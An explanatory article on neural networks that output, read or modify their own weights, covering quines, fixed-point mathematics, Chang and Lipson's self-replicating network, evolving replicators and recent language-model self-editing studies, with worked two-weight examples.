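# Self-referential neural networks that read, output or modify their own weights

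## What it means for a network to refer to its own weights

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Its weights, or parameters, are a large set of adjustable numbers that determine what the function computes. Training sets the weights, and in most systems they stay fixed afterward. The network takes in text or images and produces an answer, and its weights are not part of the input or the output. A self-referential neural network outputs its own weights, takes them as input, or changes them while it runs.

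Researchers have worked on self-referential networks since the early 1990s. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) derives a network with special units for reading and changing any of its own connections. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) describes a small network trained to output its own weights, and *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) presents a weight matrix that keeps modifying itself as data arrives. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a language model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and solved more mathematics problems afterwards. These abilities are quite different, though all are called self-reference, and a network with two weights is enough to show the differences.

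### A network with two weights

A simple example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y. The connection into the hidden unit has weight w₁ and the connection out of it has weight w₂, so h = w₁ × x and y = w₂ × h. If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 3, an input of 2 gives h = 1 and y = 3.

One such run from input to output is a forward pass. The value of h is the network's hidden state, or activation, and the next input overwrites it. If that input is 4, h becomes 2 and y becomes 6, while the weights are still 0.5 and 3. Larger networks have more of the same parts. Chang and Lipson write each layer as y = σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of further adjustable numbers (the biases) and σ is an activation function, usually a nonlinear one so that stacked layers can do more than multiply. The toy network leaves out σ and b, as do the basic self-replicating networks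 in *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* by Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022). They also state that once the architecture is fixed, the list of weights defines the function.

Training usually uses gradient descent. Suppose the correct output for the input 2 is 5. The squared error, or loss, is (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Here it is 2(y − 5) × h = −4 for w₂ and 2(y − 5) × w₂ × x = −24 for w₁. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.74 and w₂ from 3 to 3.04. The next forward pass gives about 4.5, and the loss falls to about 0.25. Training repeats this over many examples.

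The network supplied only an output to the training procedure. An external algorithm, written by a programmer, had access to every weight, computed the gradients and set the new values. Schmidhuber wanted to loosen this arrangement and asked whether a network could, at least in principle, run and improve its own procedure for changing weights.

### A program that prints itself

Ordinary software offers a cleaner case of self-reference. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. (Douglas Hofstadter coined the word, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.) Opening the file that holds the program and printing the contents does not count. Chang and Lipson give this example in the language Python:

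```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name s, and the second prints that text after inserting a copy of it into itself. Used as instructions, the text is a template for the output: "s = ", a quoted string in place of %r, a new line (\n), and the print command, with %% becoming a single %. Used as data, the same text is the string that replaces %r. The result is the two lines above, character for character. A program that had to contain a full copy of itself would never end, because each copy would have to contain another. The quine avoids this by storing one description and using it twice.

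This trick works in every general-purpose model of computation, not only in Python. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938, in two lines of a short note, and *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) covers its later influence. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states that for any machine A there is a machine R that, on any input w, behaves as A would if given both R's description and w. So for anything a program can do with a piece of code, such as print, measure or compare it, one can write a program that does it with its own code. R computes its description in the first part of its run rather than starting with it. The theorem does not cover a trained network of fixed size. Such a network has a set number of units and outputs and takes a set number of steps per forward pass, whereas the proof builds R by adding as many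 instructions around A as it needs. A typical network also has far more weights than outputs. Even if some setting of the weights would let a network use its own description in this way, the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find that setting, because it is about programs that somebody constructs.

A network can regain the theorem's benefit if its weights are chosen by design and it runs for many steps. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) constructed a network of 17,598 threshold units with weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The network works as a small general-purpose computer, and a program of 27 instructions in its memory makes it output a complete description of its own weights, memory and tape. The copy is exact because the sums are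 whole numbers, so disturbing a sum by less than one half doesn't change the result. Norton contrasts this with trained networks that output approximations of their weights and lose information in every generation. The obstacles to self-description therefore come from fixed size and training, not from networks as such.

### Three relations, and one that resembles them

θ denotes the full list of a network's weights, θ_c denotes the weight at coordinate c, and f denotes the function the network computes with those weights.

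A network *outputs its weights* if each coordinate c has a query, chosen without looking at the weights, for which f returns θ_c. The two-weight network can do this. Suppose a designer decides before training that the input 1/3 stands for "first weight" and the input 2 for "second weight". With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, the input 1/3 returns 3 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is w₁, and the input 2 returns 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is w₂. Any nonzero queries p for w₁ and q for w₂ also work, if w₁ = 1/q and w₂ = 1/p. The queries are addresses that would stay the same if the weights changed, so the network never receives its weights, and it doesn't change them. A trained network will usually meet the definition only approximately.

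A network *takes its weights as input* if some channel feeds it their current values, so that changing a weight would change the input. If the toy network receives the value of w₁, 0.5, as input, it outputs 0.75. That output matches neither of its weights, and both weights stay the same, so the network has read a weight without outputting or changing any. Full-scale networks can do this too. In the sessions that Fan and colleagues ran, the language model could inspect its weights, find no edit worth keeping and submit none.

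Reading can also make it easy for a network to list its weights. The networks of Illium and colleagues receive one weight at a time, along with three numbers for its position (layer, cell and place within the cell), and are trained to return that weight. A network could do this perfectly by copying its first input and ignoring the position. Chang and Lipson's network receives only the coordinate, so it has to produce the value itself. Both groups describe their work as self-replication, but only Chang and Lipson's network meets the definition of outputting given above.

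A network *changes its weights* if its own output specifies the change and a fixed rule only carries it out. If the rule for the toy network is "after each pass, add one tenth of the output to w₁", the input 1 yields 1.5, and w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.65. The network does this without receiving or listing any weight. The matrix of Irie and colleagues also changes its weights in this sense. Its input is the stream of data for the task, and its outputs include the quantities that determine its next modification.

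This last definition needs defending, because gradient descent also changes weights in response to a network's output. The difference is in what computes the change. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), on language models that write programs to construct their own weight edits, distinguishes between the gradient writing the weights and the model writing them. Under the one-tenth rule, the output alone determines the step, whereas in the training example above the optimiser needed the target and each weight's effect on the loss as well as the output 3. There will be borderline cases, since a designer can choose how much of the computation to put into the "fixed rule", and it is better to describe that rule than to argue over how to classify the system.

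Schmidhuber's network both reads and modifies its own weights, but it does so through separate units. A special input unit receives the value of the connection the network is currently addressing, and an output unit supplies the amount by which to change a connection. Either unit could be removed without removing the other channel.

Every network runs on its weights, but that alone does not enable it to output their values, just as being able to ride a bicycle does not enable a person to state the mechanics of balance. In the toy network, replacing the weights 0.5 and 3 with 1 and 1.5 leaves their product at 1.5, so the output is the same for every possible input. The queries 1/3 and 2 still return 0.5 and 3, which are the old network's weights but not the new one's. Running a network on its inputs therefore cannot determine what its weights are. For the network to output them correctly,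 the numbers have to reach it through some channel, or training has to make its outputs match them.

### What to ask of any such system

The claim that a network reads, outputs or changes "its own weights" does not specify which weights are involved, what mechanisms outside the network are needed, what stays fixed, or whether a change lasts.

A network can rarely refer to all of its own weights. The network in the toy example uses the numbers 1/3 and 2 but cannot report them. Chang and Lipson's network leaves out a larger part of itself, a layer of fixed random numbers that turns each coordinate into activity. In a footnote, Schmidhuber denies the name "self-referential" to earlier systems in which one network learned to change another, because only ordinary gradient descent could change some of their weights. His own design includes even the connections that do the addressing. The software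 around Fan and colleagues' model blocks edits to several parts, including the output layer and the input embedding (the table that turns pieces of text into lists of numbers).

Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, objects that neural network quines depend on external mechanisms for both training and replication, and so hardly replicate themselves. The description is fair, since a separate program has to feed in every coordinate, collect the outputs and write them into a network. Schmidgall instead trained a network to produce, character by character, the text of the program that builds and trains it. The program then saves this text to a new file and runs it. This makes replication less dependent on outside machinery, but the network now outputs its training code and none of its weights, which each generation has to learn afresh. A computer still has to execute the text,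 as it does for a Python quine. Every system relies on something outside it, so what matters is which part of the work is done there. An outside program that only stores numbers where the network's output specifies is a modest addition, but it takes over the task if it also determines which numbers to store.

Every design also keeps something fixed, and it may be the part one would expect to change. Norton runs his networks in two ways. In the version that reproduces generation after generation, one network runs and holds others as data. The stored network is copied, weights included, while the running network keeps its weights, as a cellular automaton keeps its rule. Schmidhuber's network can change any of its weights, but the formula that applies the changes is hard-wired. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the unedited model writes the edit and stays unedited throughout, and the edit takes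 effect only in the test runs that this model requests.

Cases that otherwise look alike differ in how long a change lasts. A hidden state lasts only until the next input. In the 1993 design, gradient descent adjusts the starting values of the weights between training sequences. The network's own modifications begin from those values in each sequence and last until it ends. The modern matrix works in much the same way. Training sets only the layer's initial matrix, as *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, and the matrix makes all later changes itself. The language model's edit lasts longer because it stays in the stored weights, and it needs no prompt or extra computation when the model later answers a question. But edits that last don't necessarily accumulate. Each of Fan and colleagues' sessions starts again from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaces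 the previous one. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, by contrast, the edited model makes the next edit.

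## Why a network cannot simply list its own weights

In an ordinary fully connected network, every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next, so there are never enough output units for the network to output each weight from its own unit.

### More weights than outputs

If the last layer has A inputs and B outputs, it has AB weights, one for each pair. If A is greater than 1, that is more weights than outputs. If A is 1, the last layer has exactly B weights, but the single unit that feeds it needs at least one incoming weight, so the network has at least B + 1.

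Adding outputs makes the shortfall worse. If the last hidden layer has 100 units, each new output unit can give the value of one weight but adds 100 more. The network that Chang and Lipson trained has a last hidden layer of this size and 20,100 trainable weights. Giving it one output for each of those weights would require 2.01 million weights in the last layer alone. Practical networks also have far more weights than outputs. Chang and Lipson cite two image generators that use about 12 million and 1 million weights to produce 784-pixel images, or roughly 15,000 and 1,300 weights per output.

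The same problem arises at the input. A first layer with A inputs and B units has AB weights, so whenever B exceeds 1 there are too few inputs to give each weight its own. Illium and colleagues state that a network has at least as many weights as inputs and outputs combined. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, p inputs, h hidden units and q outputs make h × (p + q) weights, which is never less than p + q. The two-weight network, with one input and one output, has exactly this minimum.

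The counting argument has exceptions. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of an image, so nine weights can produce 784 outputs. Weights can also follow a pattern that a shorter list captures. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but if every row is a multiple of a single row, 200 numbers determine it. Chang and Lipson cite earlier evidence that part of a network's weights can predict the rest, and they suggest building quines on such structure. The count therefore rules out only the plain design, in which every weight is separate and has its own output. Even a network with enough outputs would still need them to equal its weights, which is a separate and harder requirement.

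### Asking for one weight at a time

Chang and Lipson's network needs only one output unit, rather than one for each weight, because it returns only the weight at the coordinate c it receives. A full listing therefore takes as many forward passes as there are weights.

The coordinate needs a suitable encoding, and the simplest one, the plain number c, works badly. A network has a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that two inputs a distance d apart never give outputs more than K × d apart. So f(c) and f(c + 1) can differ by at most K, but neighbouring weights in a trained network may be unrelated. Suppose weight 17 is 0.3 and weight 18 is −0.2. If 20,100 coordinates are scaled to fit between 0 and 1, these two lie about 0.00005 apart, and the function has to fall by 0.5 over that distance, a slope of about 10,000. Using whole numbers reduces the slope to 0.5, but the function must still rise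 and fall thousands of times along a single input. Chang and Lipson's plot for a network with plain coordinates shows outputs that vary smoothly even though the weights jump about.

This obstacle is more practical than strict. K depends on the weights, and in a network with several layers, larger weights raise K faster than they widen the gaps between weights. But a very steep function is hard to train, and its steepness has to come from the same weights it is supposed to output.

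Chang and Lipson therefore use a one-hot code, a list of 20,100 numbers in which a single 1 marks the coordinate and the rest are 0. Any two such lists are √2 apart, so no weight has close neighbours, and the gap of 0.5 needs a slope of only about 0.35. But each weight now needs its own input line, and a trainable first layer would again give the network more weights than input lines. They therefore fill that layer with fixed random numbers, which roughly preserve the distances between inputs, and leave it out of the listing. Connecting 20,100 lines to 100 units takes about two million fixed numbers, a hundred times as many as the weights the layer helps to list. Binary addresses, which Schmidhuber used in 1993, need far fewer lines. The networks of Illium and colleagues can take positions as plain numbers because they also receive the weight's value as an input.

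### A language model written out as text

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. A model could therefore in principle write out its weights without an output unit for each, but the obstacle is the length of the output.

Numbers take many tokens to write as text. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, notes that "Hello World" takes two tokens while the shorter string "_0x50e6" takes six, because a tokenizer has compact codes only for patterns that recur. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) counted the tokens needed to write out a network of 13,586 weights, using the token counter for the language model Claude Opus 5.5. Each weight took an average of 4.63 tokens with three decimals and 4.61 with two, but only 2.63 when written as a whole number of thousandths.

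The model in Fan and colleagues' sessions has 27 billion weights, which at 4.63 tokens each make about 125 billion tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, and Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Opus 5* lists a window of a million tokens for that model. The weights would fill 125,000 such windows, or about 71,000 in the format that uses fewer tokens. Another model's tokenizer will give a different figure, but even at one token per weight the text would fill 27,000 windows. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, lists a native window of 262,144 tokens, extensible to a million. Claude Opus 5 can write less at once than it can read, at most 128,000 tokens in a reply, so listing the weights at 4.63 tokens each would take nearly a million replies.

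The networks that language models read or write in full are tiny by comparison. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 complete networks of about 125,000 weights as text, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of 27 billion. Three sessions still reached the output limit of 128,000 tokens while working on an answer. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights in a single reply, but all except 815 of them were zero. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same kind of task, reached its output limit before writing any weights in 5 of 9 runs.

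Splitting the list of weights into pieces lets each piece fit in a network's context window, but it doesn't shorten the list. Soro, Andreis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation*, trained a generator that writes other networks' weights in a compressed code, with one group of tokens for each block of weights. When the sequence is too long for one window, the generator continues in the next, starting from the last tokens of the one before. They point out that the number of tokens still grows with the number of weights. A network that described itself this way would also have to list the weights of its decoder, the network that turns the code back into weights.

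### Weights that equal their own outputs

A network asked for one weight at a time doesn't need to hold the whole list, but it must still output the correct values. If w_c is the weight at coordinate c, the network's function f has to satisfy f(c) = w_c for every c. Because f depends on all the weights, the unknowns appear on both sides of every equation. A list of weights that solves these equations is a fixed point, meaning that a network with those weights outputs the same list. Illium and colleagues allow for rounding by accepting an "ε-fixpoint", in which each output lies within a small distance ε of its weight.

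The two-weight network is small enough to solve by hand. Let the fixed number r₁ = 2 stand for the first coordinate and r₂ = 4 for the second, so that f(c) = w₁ × w₂ × r_c. The equations are

w₁ = 2 × w₁ × w₂

w₂ = 4 × w₁ × w₂

If neither weight is zero, dividing the first equation by w₁ gives w₂ = 0.5, and dividing the second by w₂ gives w₁ = 0.25. If either weight is zero, both outputs are zero, so both weights must be zero. The only exact solutions are therefore (0.25, 0.5) and (0, 0).

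Regeneration, which repeatedly feeds the outputs back in as weights, fails to find the first solution here even when it starts nearby. If both weights start 10% too low, at 0.225 and 0.45, their product is 0.81 of its correct value, so both outputs are 0.81 of the solution. These outputs become the new weights. Each pass squares the factor, so the next outputs are 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.656 of the solution.

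| Passes | Starting 10% below | Starting 10% above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 21.1 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 446 |

Weights that start below the non-zero solution go to zero, and weights that start above it grow without bound. Near that solution, each pass roughly doubles a small error (1.01 becomes 1.0201), whereas near zero, each pass almost eliminates it. In general, the weights go to zero if the product w₁ × w₂ is smaller in size than 1/8 and grow without bound if it is larger. They reach (0.25, 0.5) only if the product is exactly 1/8 or −1/8, and on a computer a rounding error can be enough to prevent that.

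Depth makes the instability stronger. In a network with L layers of trainable weights, no biases, and units that are either linear or set negative values to zero, multiplying every weight by s multiplies every output by s to the power L. With two or more layers, a small error in the overall scale of any non-zero solution therefore grows about L-fold per pass, moving the weights away from that solution. Larger experiments fit this pattern. Illium and colleagues report that repeatedly applying randomly initialised networks to themselves drives the weights to zero or infinity, while training them to self-replicate usually produces non-zero fixpoints, accurate to within 10⁻⁷. Chang and Lipson's network also went to the zero quine under regeneration alone.

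### When a solution must exist

For some networks, one can prove that a non-zero solution exists without finding it. Suppose the network's final step is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose value lies strictly between 0 and 1. If all N weights are between 0 and 1, querying the network at all N coordinates gives another list of N numbers between 0 and 1, which changes continuously with the weights. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed N-dimensional cube into itself maps at least one point to itself. That point is a list of weights that the network outputs exactly, and none of them is zero because a sigmoid never reaches 0.

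With a single weight, the reason is visible on a graph of the output against the weight, for weights from 0 to 1. The curve starts above the diagonal line where output equals weight, because the output at 0 is positive, and ends below it, because the output at 1 is less than 1. The curve is unbroken, so it has to cross the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions.

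Adding a sigmoid to the two-weight network, with the same r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 4, gives a solution near (0.832, 0.961). When regeneration starts from (0.25, 0.5), the weights now climb to about (0.56, 0.62), then (0.67, 0.80), and settle at the solution. The weights in the earlier version shrank to zero because its output was linear, so self-reference alone does not cause the collapse.

The argument shows much less for the many common activation functions that map 0 to 0. If all weights and biases are zero, every output is zero, so the zero quine is always a solution, and it may be the only one. For example, tanh, another S-shaped curve, has values between −1 and 1, so Brouwer's theorem applies to the cube from −1 to 1 and guarantees a solution. But if the two-weight network ends in tanh and both fixed numbers are 0.5, each output is at most half the size of either weight. The weights can then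 equal the outputs only if both are zero, so the guaranteed solution is the worthless zero quine. With linear outputs, there may be no cube that the network maps into itself, and then the theorem does not apply.

Even a non-zero solution may not be useful. The sigmoid network answers its two queries correctly, and for any other input x it computes the sigmoid of 0.799 × x. That function results from using 2 and 4 as the queries, not from any intended use. In general, there are N equations for N unknown weights, which typically leaves isolated solutions and no freedom to adjust the weights for another task. A designer who also wants the network to classify images must choose among the existing solutions, accept approximate self-output, or change the fixed parts.

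Changing the fixed parts can make the problem too easy. A designer who first picks two non-zero weights for the linear network can always find queries that return them, but then the network only outputs what the designer put in. Filling a layer with random numbers before training avoids this, because nobody chose those numbers to fit the weights.

### A target that moves

Brouwer's theorem also doesn't show how to find the solution. Training has an unusual difficulty because the network's labels are its own weights, so each training step changes the correct answers. In a task like recognising cats, the labels stay fixed as the weights change. Chang and Lipson call the loss a "moving target". Updating the target after every small batch would take a lot of computation, so they copy the weights at the start of each pass through the coordinates and train against that copy. With batches of ten,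 training updates the weights about 2,000 times before the copy is replaced.

A single step in the linear two-weight network shows the effect. With the weights again at (0.225, 0.45), the outputs are 0.2025 and 0.405, and the self-replicating loss is about 0.0025. One gradient step of size 0.1, with the current weights as frozen targets, raises the outputs to 0.2257 and 0.4514. These nearly match the targets, so the loss measured against the old weights falls about a thousandfold. But the same step also changes the weights to 0.2453 and 0.4601. Measured against these new weights, the loss is about 0.0005, which is still about a fifth of its starting value.

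Taking a fresh copy of the weights as targets after every step does not solve this problem. The weights settle at about (0.255, 0.465), where the network outputs 0.237 and 0.474, so one output is too low and the other too high. Both outputs depend on the weights only through the product w₁ × w₂, and at this point changing the product would reduce the loss on one output exactly as fast as it increased the loss on the other. Training therefore stops there, although an exact solution, (0.25, 0.5), is close by. If the gradient also accounts for the targets changing with the weights, training from the same start does reach that solution. But the loss is also zero at (0, 0), so it does not favor the useful solution, and the starting weights determine which one training approaches.

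## Networks trained to output their own weights

In 2018 Chang and Lipson trained what was, to their knowledge, the first neural network to replicate itself. They were inspired by natural selection, in which organisms copy themselves with occasional errors, the better replicators spread, and the population improves without a designer. AI systems might improve in the same way if they could replicate. A network would have to output its weights accurately enough for the copy to work and make further copies, and later copies would have to inherit the differences that arise.

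### The experiment of 2018

The network receives a weight's coordinate as a one-hot code and returns one number. Its first layer is a fixed random projection. Because the code contains a single 1, this layer outputs the 100 random numbers that belong to that coordinate. Two hidden layers of 100 units and a single output unit follow. The two 100 × 100 weight matrices and the 100 weights into the output unit account for all 20,100 trainable parameters, so the network apparently has no trainable biases.

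Training lowers the self-replicating loss, the sum of the squared differences between the weights θ_c and the network's outputs f(c):

L = Σ (f(c) − θ_c)², over all coordinates c

Chang and Lipson compute the test loss at the end of each epoch (one pass through the coordinates), after replacing the frozen targets with the current weights. The loss therefore measures how well the network outputs its current weights, rather than the earlier weights it was trained to match.

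They compared six versions of gradient descent over 30 epochs. Adamax, which adapts the step size for each weight, did best. With Adagrad the loss rose, and with RMSprop it exploded from the start. They also tried hill-climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. It needed about 5,000 epochs to match what plain gradient descent reached in 10. Hill-climbing could considerably improve the solution from plain gradient descent, but not the one from Adamax. They take this as a sign that Adamax had reached a local optimum, where no small change helps.

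Their best result came from alternating one epoch of Adamax with regeneration, which replaces all the weights with the network's outputs for them. Regeneration alone led to the zero quine, but alternating the two avoided this and reduced the loss far more than Adamax alone.

| Stage | Self-replicating loss | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| After 100 epochs of Adamax | 32.10 | 0.040 |
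| After ten rounds of optimisation and regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

The values in the last column are root-mean-square errors, although Chang and Lipson define them as the average absolute difference between weight and output. Each value is obtained by dividing the loss by 20,100 and taking the square root. In the second row, 32.10 / 20,100 is 0.0016, and its square root is 0.040. Root-mean-square errors give large differences more influence than a plain average does.

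Whether an error of 0.0065 is small depends on the size of the weights. Before training, the outputs have no systematic relation to the weights, so the loss is roughly the sum of the squared weights plus the sum of the squared outputs. A typical weight therefore can't have been much larger than 0.067 at the start, and always outputting 0 would have done no worse than the untrained network. Shrinking the weights also lowers the loss. Halving them all would cut it by roughly three quarters, even if the outputs were still unrelated to them.

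The size of the weights matters most when interpreting the final error of 0.0065, because Chang and Lipson themselves compare regeneration to statistical shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero. They consider the solution non-trivial because its weights have the order of magnitude one would see in a normal network. That rules out the zero quine, whose weights are all zero, but it doesn't show how much of the sixfold drop in error, from 0.040, came from better copying and how much from smaller weights. Dividing the error by the typical size of the weights at each stage would have shown this.

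### Better than chance

Chang and Lipson use the self-replicating quotient, a measure from a 2009 paper by Adams and Lipson, to judge whether such a result is trivial. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the replicator produces a copy of a given quality and the probability that such a copy arises by chance. They cite earlier estimates of less than 0.69 for a set of self-copying tiles and at least 46.05 for animals. Their network scores 6.44 after training with Adamax and 10.06 after regeneration. To calculate the probability of a chance copy, they assume that a random network's outputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which they call "a big assumption".

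The paper gives no formula for the network's quotient, but both values equal the natural logarithm of 20,100 divided by the loss. By this formula the untrained network scores 5.41, so most of the 6.44 was there before training began. The untrained network's outputs and weights are all close to zero, so its error is only 0.067, compared with about 0.29 for outputs spread evenly over the assumed range. The zero quine, a trivial solution with a loss of zero, would score infinity, which is higher than any living thing, so the quotient can't show that the network's copying is non-trivial. The loss did fall, however, from 90.16 to 0.86.

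### Copying and reading digits

Chang and Lipson then trained a network both to output its own weights and to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images. The coordinate feeds 50 units and the image feeds another 50, both through fixed random projections. Ten extra outputs give a probability for each digit, bringing the number of trainable weights to 21,100. The training loss is the self-replicating loss plus 0.01 times the classification loss.

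After 30 epochs the network classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. Both losses fell in the first few epochs, but then the self-replicating loss rose while the classification loss kept falling. With longer training, classification converged and the self-replicating loss exploded. Chang and Lipson conclude that a network becomes harder to replicate as it specialises, and compare this with animals that stop reproducing when food is short.

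A conflict between two tasks would explain why one loss falls more slowly than it would alone, but not why the sum of the two losses also rose, since gradient descent is supposed to lower that sum. The sum may have risen because the targets for replication move during training. A step that improves digit recognition also changes the weights the network must output, and the gradient doesn't include the effect of that change. The network's predictions of its own weights can then get worse even if some other setting of the weights would do both tasks well. Chang and Lipson report no run in which the gradient accounts for the moving targets, so their experiment cannot separate a real conflict between the tasks from a side effect of the training method.

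### Whether the network is a quine

Chang and Lipson define a quine as a network whose self-replicating loss is exactly zero. They acknowledge that their network's loss doesn't reach zero, but say that replication in nature is noisy too. That comparison holds only if an imperfect copy can itself make copies. They don't report whether a second network that uses the trained network's outputs as its weights can copy itself without further training.

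The output also leaves out the 2.01 million fixed numbers in the projection, so it covers only 1% of the network. A copy needs the same projection, because the weights match the outputs only for those random addresses. A programmer could save space by generating the projection from a seed, a single number from which a standard procedure always derives the same sequence. The copy would still have to get the seed and the procedure from outside.

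Chang and Lipson's paper partly answers Schmidgall's later objection that the machinery for training and replication lies outside the network. The mathematician John von Neumann, who designed a self-replicating machine in the 1940s, argued that a non-trivial replicator needs a description of itself, a mechanism that copies descriptions, and a mechanism that embeds the copier in the replicator. None of these replicates on its own. Chang and Lipson apply his argument to their network, treating the coordinate system as the description, the function that the network computes as the copier, and the random projection as the embedding mechanism.

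The first match is doubtful because the same coordinate system would serve any network with 20,100 weights, so it contains no information about this one. In von Neumann's design, the description determines which machine gets built. Norton's hand-built networks follow that design more closely. One of them, with 143 units, reads its own description from a tape twice. On the first reading it builds the described network in the next block of memory, and on the second it copies the description onto the next tape. It then hands control to the new network. This needs no outside program to turn output into weights, but it still needs a fixed network that runs all the others.

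The program that queries and installs the weights is the weaker part of Schmidgall's case, because it works identically for every network and contributes none of the values. The optimiser contributes a great deal. In the most successful run, an epoch of Adamax accompanied every regeneration, so an outside algorithm with access to every weight and every error kept correcting the copies. Without that correction, the weights went to zero.

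### Copies that can make copies

A replicating network's copies should be able to replicate without repair, as an organism's offspring can. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, write that neural network quines became infertile after some generations because imperfect copying destroyed their ability to do their second task. Chang and Lipson's 2018 paper reports no such test, and they say regeneration cannot be used for the network that also reads digits. But copying errors do tend to build up. In the two-weight network, for example, each regeneration roughly doubled a small error.

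The networks of Illium and colleagues, which also receive each weight's current value, follow a design that Thomas Gabor and colleagues introduced in 2019. Such a network can act on any network of a suitable form, receiving that network's weights one at a time and outputting the weights of a third network. It replicates itself when it acts on its own weights and outputs the same weights. After training, the errors are usually below 10⁻⁷, tens of thousands of times smaller than Chang and Lipson's best typical error.

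The difference has a simple explanation when the network is linear, as the basic versions are. However many layers it has, its output is a weighted sum of its four inputs:

output = a₁ × value + a₂ × layer + a₃ × cell + a₄ × place

If a₁ is 1 and the other three coefficients are 0, the network returns every weight unchanged. This places just four conditions on the weights, whereas a network that receives only coordinates has to satisfy a separate equation for each weight. But a network with these coefficients would also return any other network's weights unchanged.

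This may also be why a second task does less harm here. *Self-Replication Goals*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Gabor, Illium and colleagues, reports that an additional task can even stabilise self-replication when the two tasks have separate inputs and outputs. In the linear case, an extra input x adds a coefficient to the sum. The network can learn to multiply x by a fixed number by setting that coefficient to the right value, without affecting the other four.

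Illium and colleagues tested harder tasks with an "organism network", in which a small self-replicating network replaces each weight. When the organism network had to add two numbers, all the small networks could learn to replicate while contributing to the sum. When it had to classify digits, shrunk to 15 × 15 pixels, some small networks specialised in replication and others in classification. Removing the replication specialists left the accuracy almost unchanged. So replication can conflict with other work in this design as well, depending on the task.

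A network that copies its own weights accurately may not stay accurate when the copying is repeated. Illium and colleagues slightly disturbed their trained networks and then applied them to themselves repeatedly. The networks stayed accurate for more rounds than the replicators in earlier studies, some even under fairly strong noise, but repeated copying could still make them diverge.

In 2021 Ettore Randazzo, Luca Versari and Alexander Mordvintsev published a paper on "recursively fertile" replicators, whose offspring can also replicate. Pedersen and colleagues write that the networks were trained to be "sinks" in the space of possible weights, so that a slightly disturbed parent still produces a child close to the undisturbed original. Errors then shrink over the generations. If each copy halves the error, for example, a disturbance of 10% falls below 0.1% after seven copies.

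A perfect sink would be useless for evolution, however, because it would erase every difference from the original, including improvements, before selection could act on it for long. Randazzo and colleagues avoid this by dividing the weights. Some pass to the child as exact copies, while the network generates the others with variations. Pedersen and colleagues credit the exactly copied part with making the replicators stable. A difference in that part could also persist from parent to child. But the variation was trained for transformations defined in advance, so the offspring did not evolve in an open-ended way.

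### Replicators that evolve

Schmidgall's networks output the text of the program that trains them. Like the other projects that went furthest with evolution, this one did not require a network to output a complete list of its own weights. Each network is an LSTM, which processes a sequence one item at a time while keeping a memory of earlier items, and each output becomes part of the next input.

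The copies in this basic version are exact, so Schmidgall added an explicit mutation step. Each program produces two offspring with random changes to the learning rate (the step size in training) and the numbers of hidden units, noise inputs and extra outputs. At most 16 programs can run at once, and a supervising program stops the oldest when a new one would exceed the limit. Programs that learn to copy themselves quickly therefore leave more descendants. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to a successful copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the average number of hidden units rose from 16 to 31.

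This is evolution without an explicit measure of fitness, but on a small scale. Selection tuned a few settings that an engineer could also have tuned, and the program's structure never changed. Schmidgall also points out that it is not obvious why training a network to copy itself is useful, since a computer can copy any file in an instant.

In most models of evolution, the programmer decides how often mutations occur and what they look like. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), the network does the copying, so its mistakes are the mutations, and the rate of mistakes can itself evolve.

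Their networks copy a genotype of 100 bits. A separate network, trained beforehand and then frozen, translates the genotype into Python code that specifies layers and training settings. Weights are not inherited, so every new network starts with random ones and trains on 57,000 digit images and 57,000 artificial genotypes. It then classifies 3,000 new images while copying its own genotype, and its accuracy determines its expected number of offspring. A copying error changes the child's genotype and may stop its code from running, in which case the child dies. Like Gabor's networks, these learn to copy whatever they receive, which in the final step is their own genotype.

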